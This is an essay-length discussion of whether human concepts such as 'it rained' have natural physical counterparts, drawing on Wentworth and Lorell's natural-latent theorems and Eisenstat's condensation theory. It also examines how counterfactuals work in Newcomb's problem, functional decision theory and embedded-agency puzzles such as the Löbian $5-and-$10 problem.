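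Wentworth's reply is plausible, but it concerns whether a mind can learn a concept, not how simple the concept is. A visitor from another planet could presumably learn what a successful picnic is by watching enough picnics, but the concept would still include many facts about human appetites and manners. So Soto's suspicion about step 1 could be right even if every intelligent being could grasp every human concept.

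### What the theorems guarantee

The case for convergence also lacked adequate mathematics when Soto wrote the essay. In 2023, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who shares Wentworth's hope, explained that hope's appeal using the example of a box of gas. Suppose we must predict one particle's velocity after a long time. If we know the starting state imperfectly, our best prediction is a standard distribution of velocities that depends on the average energy. A much more intelligent being could do no better unless it could simulate the whole box exactly, so it too would need the concept of energy.

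The hope is that concepts such as "tree" and "window" work in a similar way. But Soares found that one of Wentworth's main theorems applied only to an infinite number of variables, and there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth later conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. Soares also guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would heavily influence which ones it attends to.

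Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer the complaint about infinity. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
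- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly satisfies both. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give you practically no information about a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation. This is because everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable is something they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if Alice's variable satisfies mediation and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, then it is natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice has this guarantee only if hers can be worked out from each of them alone.

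The results still hold approximately when there are small errors in both conditions. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The two results usually agree. After seeing one batch, the remaining uncertainty about the other's result averages 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result. Soares could not get a definite number for 2,000 flips from the earlier theorem.

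Redundancy is the more useful condition for the recipe. Suppose X₁ is the state of the lawn in the park and X₂ is the state of the surrounding streets. If either is enough to tell whether it rained, then we can determine the value of "it rained" from the physical world without consulting anybody's beliefs. The correct-application reading of P(m | w) didn't allow this. "It rained" probably fails mediation, since heavy rain leaves both the lawn and the streets wetter than light rain does. But redundancy alone ensures that anyone whose variables fully explain the link between lawn and streets could work out from them whether it rained. It is harder to find two separate parts of the world that each reveal whether a picnic went well.

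The assumptions are demanding. Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and Bob's variable must explain the whole connection between those parts. A given pair of parts may have no natural latent. In the discussion of the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth acknowledges that the theorems do not always hold when the observers' predictions only roughly agree, although a version based on algorithmic information does. Wentworth and Lorell note that even where natural latents exist, people still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

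Redundancy is also a strict condition for everyday concepts to meet. A reader commenting on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of a bathroom where a fogged mirror and goose pimples both depend on the temperature. Once we have seen the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from our skin, yet we still do not know the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that in such cases there is always a coarser variable, here roughly "cold enough to fog the mirror", that we can determine from either observation. Their 2025 proof failed. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) describe finding the flaw after about 20 hours of work and report numerical evidence that the conjecture was true anyway.

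Lorell (2026) then proved it in August with the help of language models, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, and a computer has checked the proof. The total error of the coarser variable is at most 1,771 times that of the original. A yes-or-no observation carries at most one bit, so for such an observation the bound is useful only if the original error is below about 0.0006 bits. Readers soon lowered the factor to 698 and then to 96, and one of them showed that it cannot be below 1.948. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

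Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole systems of concepts at different levels, such as a cluster of data points and the larger group it belongs to. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. His theory also allows for looser matches. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) considers two observers who summarize a random walk, a path built from many random steps, by recording its position at different moments. Their variables do not correspond one to one, but a few of one observer's variables are enough to estimate any one of the other's with reasonable confidence. Eisenstat does not yet know how widely this holds, and he is still looking for less artificial examples. A scene containing a tree is already difficult, because the shape of a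 large branch is partly information about the shape of the tree.

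## Whether the diagnosis extends to possible worlds and an agent's own choices

Commenters on *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* argued mainly about whether anyone needs counterfactuals. One found it less confusing to talk about possible worlds. The reply was that this is the same question, because we need the same intuitions about causes to tell whether an imagined world is possible.

That answer is right about Soto's examples, though not about every use of possible worlds. Someone who hasn't heard about yesterday's weather can list the worlds that fit her evidence and give each a probability. Once she learns that it was sunny, no world left on the list has rain that day. To ask about a rainy picnic, she must choose which of the things she knows to give up and which to keep, which is Goodman's problem again. Lewis's theory uses possible worlds and still needs a ranking of them.

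A reader of another LessWrong post, *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, suggested asking only what a system will do in a similar setup, since nobody knows the future yet. This works well for the post's example, a 1,000-ohm resistor with 1 volt across it and 1 milliamp through it. Those values are the same whether the power supply holds the voltage or the current constant. An engineer can tell the two circuits apart by swapping in a 2,000-ohm resistor, which halves the current if the voltage is held constant and doubles the voltage if the current is. But nobody can rerun yesterday's picnic like that. A rainy picnic next month is informative only if it resembles yesterday's in the respects that matter, and somebody has to choose those respects.

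The reader who preferred possible worlds also argued that physics makes Soto's question meaningless. If the laws are deterministic, the early universe fixed everything that has happened since, and if they are random, it fixed the probabilities. Another commenter replied that the question is meaningful because it can be answered.

Determinism rules out rain yesterday, given the actual early universe. But it makes physical counterfactuals easier to answer, because each altered state has exactly one future. The reply works for counterfactuals that specify the altered state, but it is incomplete for the everyday question about the picnic, which doesn't specify one.

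### Changing the hand or changing the decision

Soto's essay doesn't discuss decision theory or counterfactuals about one's own choices. Such counterfactuals are still a good test of his diagnosis, because anyone comparing two options asks what would happen under each but will carry out at most one.

The standard hard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty otherwise.

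In causal decision theory, the agent intervenes on her physical act. The prediction has already been made, so the probability p that the opaque box is full is the same whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, she intervenes on the output of her decision procedure. The predictor studied that procedure, so the prediction changes with its output. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

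| What changes in the counterfactual | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hand's movement, opaque box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Only the hand's movement, opaque box empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| The decision procedure that the predictor read | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 better in both rows where only the hand moves. In the last row, one-boxing is $979,000 better, and it would still be better with any predictor who was right more than 50.05% of the time.

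The choice resembles the one in Soto's election example. If only the hand changes, the prediction no longer matches the act, just as changing only the final vote count means it no longer matches the ballots. Changing the decision procedure is like changing the voters' minds. The prediction and the act then usually agree, but more of the past has to be different.

If somebody had completely solved ontology identification, we would know which movements count as taking one box, which processes in the agent's brain make up her decision procedure, and which of the predictor's notes describe it. One-boxers and two-boxers could agree on all this and still disagree about what to change in the counterfactual. Their disagreement doesn't arise because "taking one box" covers many physical movements, as "raising total cholesterol" covered many diets, because the agent gets the same money whichever hand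 she uses.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for changing the procedure on the grounds that agents who do so end up richer. Defenders of two-boxing reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that the agent can't affect what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent chooses, not to how she reasons. This is a fair defence of the problem, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a two-boxer can grant that one-boxers usually leave richer and still hold that each would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes, given what was already in them. Deciding which comparison matters is close to deciding where to intervene.

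Functional decision theory also has a drawback when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor fills the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who follows the theory sees the million and still leaves the $1,000. When the agent imagines taking both, she imagines that the second box would probably have been empty, even though she can see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result and compare it to paying a driver who rescued you from the desert only because she could tell that you would pay.

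The right intervention may depend on what the counterfactual is for. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes separates the counterfactuals people use for control from those they use to reason about evidence, and thinks accounts like Lewis's have trouble because they use one relation for both. A LessWrong comment, *I think there is "machinery that underlies counterfactual reasoning"*, treats the choice of counterfactuals for decisions as a question for decision theory. If so, Soto could be right about counterfactuals involving picnics and elections even if his argument doesn't help with Newcomb's problem.

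### Who else is making the same decision

Ontology identification does matter for the narrower question of what else in the world depends on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even if their designs differ, because they compute the same function. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink.

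They use the distinction to treat Newcomb's problem differently from a case with the same payoffs. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who treats her choice as evidence refuses to smoke, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, contains no model of her decision.

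In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask whether a robot should act as though it also controls a second robot with the same program and experiences. They say the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". They mention the idea that control drops off sharply as the other agent becomes less similar, but they don't know how this would work.

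This is close to the difficulty Soto describes, because "my decision" is a human concept with unclear physical boundaries. On 7 March 2024, a year after the essay on counterfactuals, Soto posted "Evidential Correlations are Subjective, and it might be a problem". An evidential correlation is the degree to which one agent's choice is evidence about another's. Soto thinks these correlations depend on the observer, much as he had concluded about natural abstractions a month earlier. This dependence is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

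### When a program could not have answered otherwise

A harder problem arises when the agent knows its own program. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and choose the best input. Emmy's choice is part of her world, and she makes only one, so it isn't clear what it means to compare it with the choices she doesn't make.

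Their main example is a choice between $5 and $10. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can't find the value of the $10 by conditioning, because the calculation divides zero by zero. An agent that uses logical proofs can do worse. Suppose a program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

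1. Suppose that S has a proof. With enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
3. So a proof of S would make S true, and the program can prove this about itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of S would make S true can also prove S.

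The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example toward this result by having the program take the $5 when it finds a proof. A program that looks for the shortest proof about either option takes the $10 here, but it can still go wrong when the payoffs are the same but the world is harder to predict.

In the comments on *$1000 USD Prize*, Chris Leong (2022) attributed the problem to using logic's "if" in place of the counterfactual "if". Another reader pointed out that conditioning also fails. Leong then agreed that the problem was broader than he had realized, but he still thought it was hard only for certain kinds of system.

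A little uncertainty about what an agent will do doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who must choose between $1 and $100. She almost always takes the $1, and takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray strikes her circuits, after which she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she conditions on taking the $100, she expects to lose $900, so she keeps taking the $1.

Another remedy is for the agent to try each action at random now and then and learn from the results, much as the reader of the resistor post recommended. Demski and Garrabrant object with the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her character. The interviewer might not predict a rare, random theft, so it could be profitable. She wouldn't learn from such thefts that a settled policy of stealing would keep her from being hired.

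The problem arises directly in functional decision theory. If a deterministic program returns "one-box" on a certain input, then supposing that it returned "two-box" on that input is a logical counterfactual, a supposition that contradicts mathematics or logic. No worldstate corresponds to it, just as none corresponds to 6,288 + 1,048 having a different sum. On the correct-application reading, Soto's recipe therefore returns no answer, as with the angry household ghost.

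There are nearby physical states, but they are relevant to other questions. A hardware fault could make the machine print "two-box", but the predictor, who read the program, would still have expected one-boxing. Alternatively, an engineer could have installed a different program before the predictor looked. That physical counterfactual is valid for the engineer, but it doesn't obviously help the program, which has to decide what to return as it is. Demski and Garrabrant remark that anyone who considers swapping agents has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, which is most of the work of constructing the counterfactual.

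Yudkowsky and Soares calculate their numbers by adding a variable for the function's output to a causal model, with arrows to the act and the prediction, and applying do() to that variable. The calculation is routine once someone supplies the arrows, but they have no method for finding the arrows from observation and experiment, as Pearl's work provides for ordinary causes. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They are encouraged that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. This is weaker support than it seems, because those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent may already know what its program returns.

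### Justifying counterfactuals without using them

Leong thinks that people can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals* he asks why agents don't adopt crazy ones, such as expecting the world to explode if they publish a post. The natural answer is that such agents would do badly, but to say so we have to imagine agents with different habits of thought in a range of possible worlds and compare the results. We first need some idea of which worlds are possible, and an agent that starts from a given set of worlds will tend to approve of reasoning based on that set. Leong accepts this circular justification as better than none, but admits that he struggles to see how to get from there to a concrete theory.

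In the prize announcement, he considers the objection that needing counterfactuals to justify counterfactuals is different from needing them to understand counterfactuals. He replies that someone without the concept could manipulate the symbols but wouldn't understand what they meant. The objection still seems strong, because his argument shows only that the justification is circular, and people often understand things, such as memory, that they can't justify without relying on them.

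Leong had offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea, which went to the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022) for *Some Thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*. In tailcalled's view, causality is real, while counterfactuals are altered versions of a causal system that people invent to ask questions about it. Decision counterfactuals concern one's own actions, as in "if I drink my tea". Theory counterfactuals concern other variables, as in "if this battery were always fully charged". Decision counterfactuals depend on a boundary between the agent and the world, so tailcalled can drink the tea on the table, but someone in another city can't.

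By this division, the picnic and the election are theory counterfactuals, and Newcomb's problem involves a decision counterfactual. A commenter suggested that people who find counterfactuals paradoxical are mostly thinking about their own behaviour, and blame counterfactuals for problems caused by self-reference. Tailcalled thought this was a good way to put it. The suggestion fits the $5 program, which goes wrong by proving things about itself, whereas the picnic question does not refer to the person asking it.

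Tailcalled tries to weaken the circularity Leong describes by appealing to evolution. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and some leave more descendants than others. If those that reason causally multiply faster, causal reasoning spreads, and nobody has to imagine what the others would have done. Tailcalled concedes that the circularity may return when we say that these organisms multiplied because they reasoned causally. Another commenter objects that judging whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory.

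The evolutionary story avoids that objection as an account of where human counterfactuals came from, since counting descendants requires no decision theory. It is less useful as a guide to which counterfactuals to use. Tailcalled's argument for causal decision theory assumes that a program affects the world only through its output, and tailcalled notes that this fails if, for example, the code is public. Newcomb's predictor can likewise read the agent's code. Our ancestors presumably met few predictors who were right 99% of the time, so the habits they passed on are weak evidence about whether a counterfactual should change the hand or the decision procedure.
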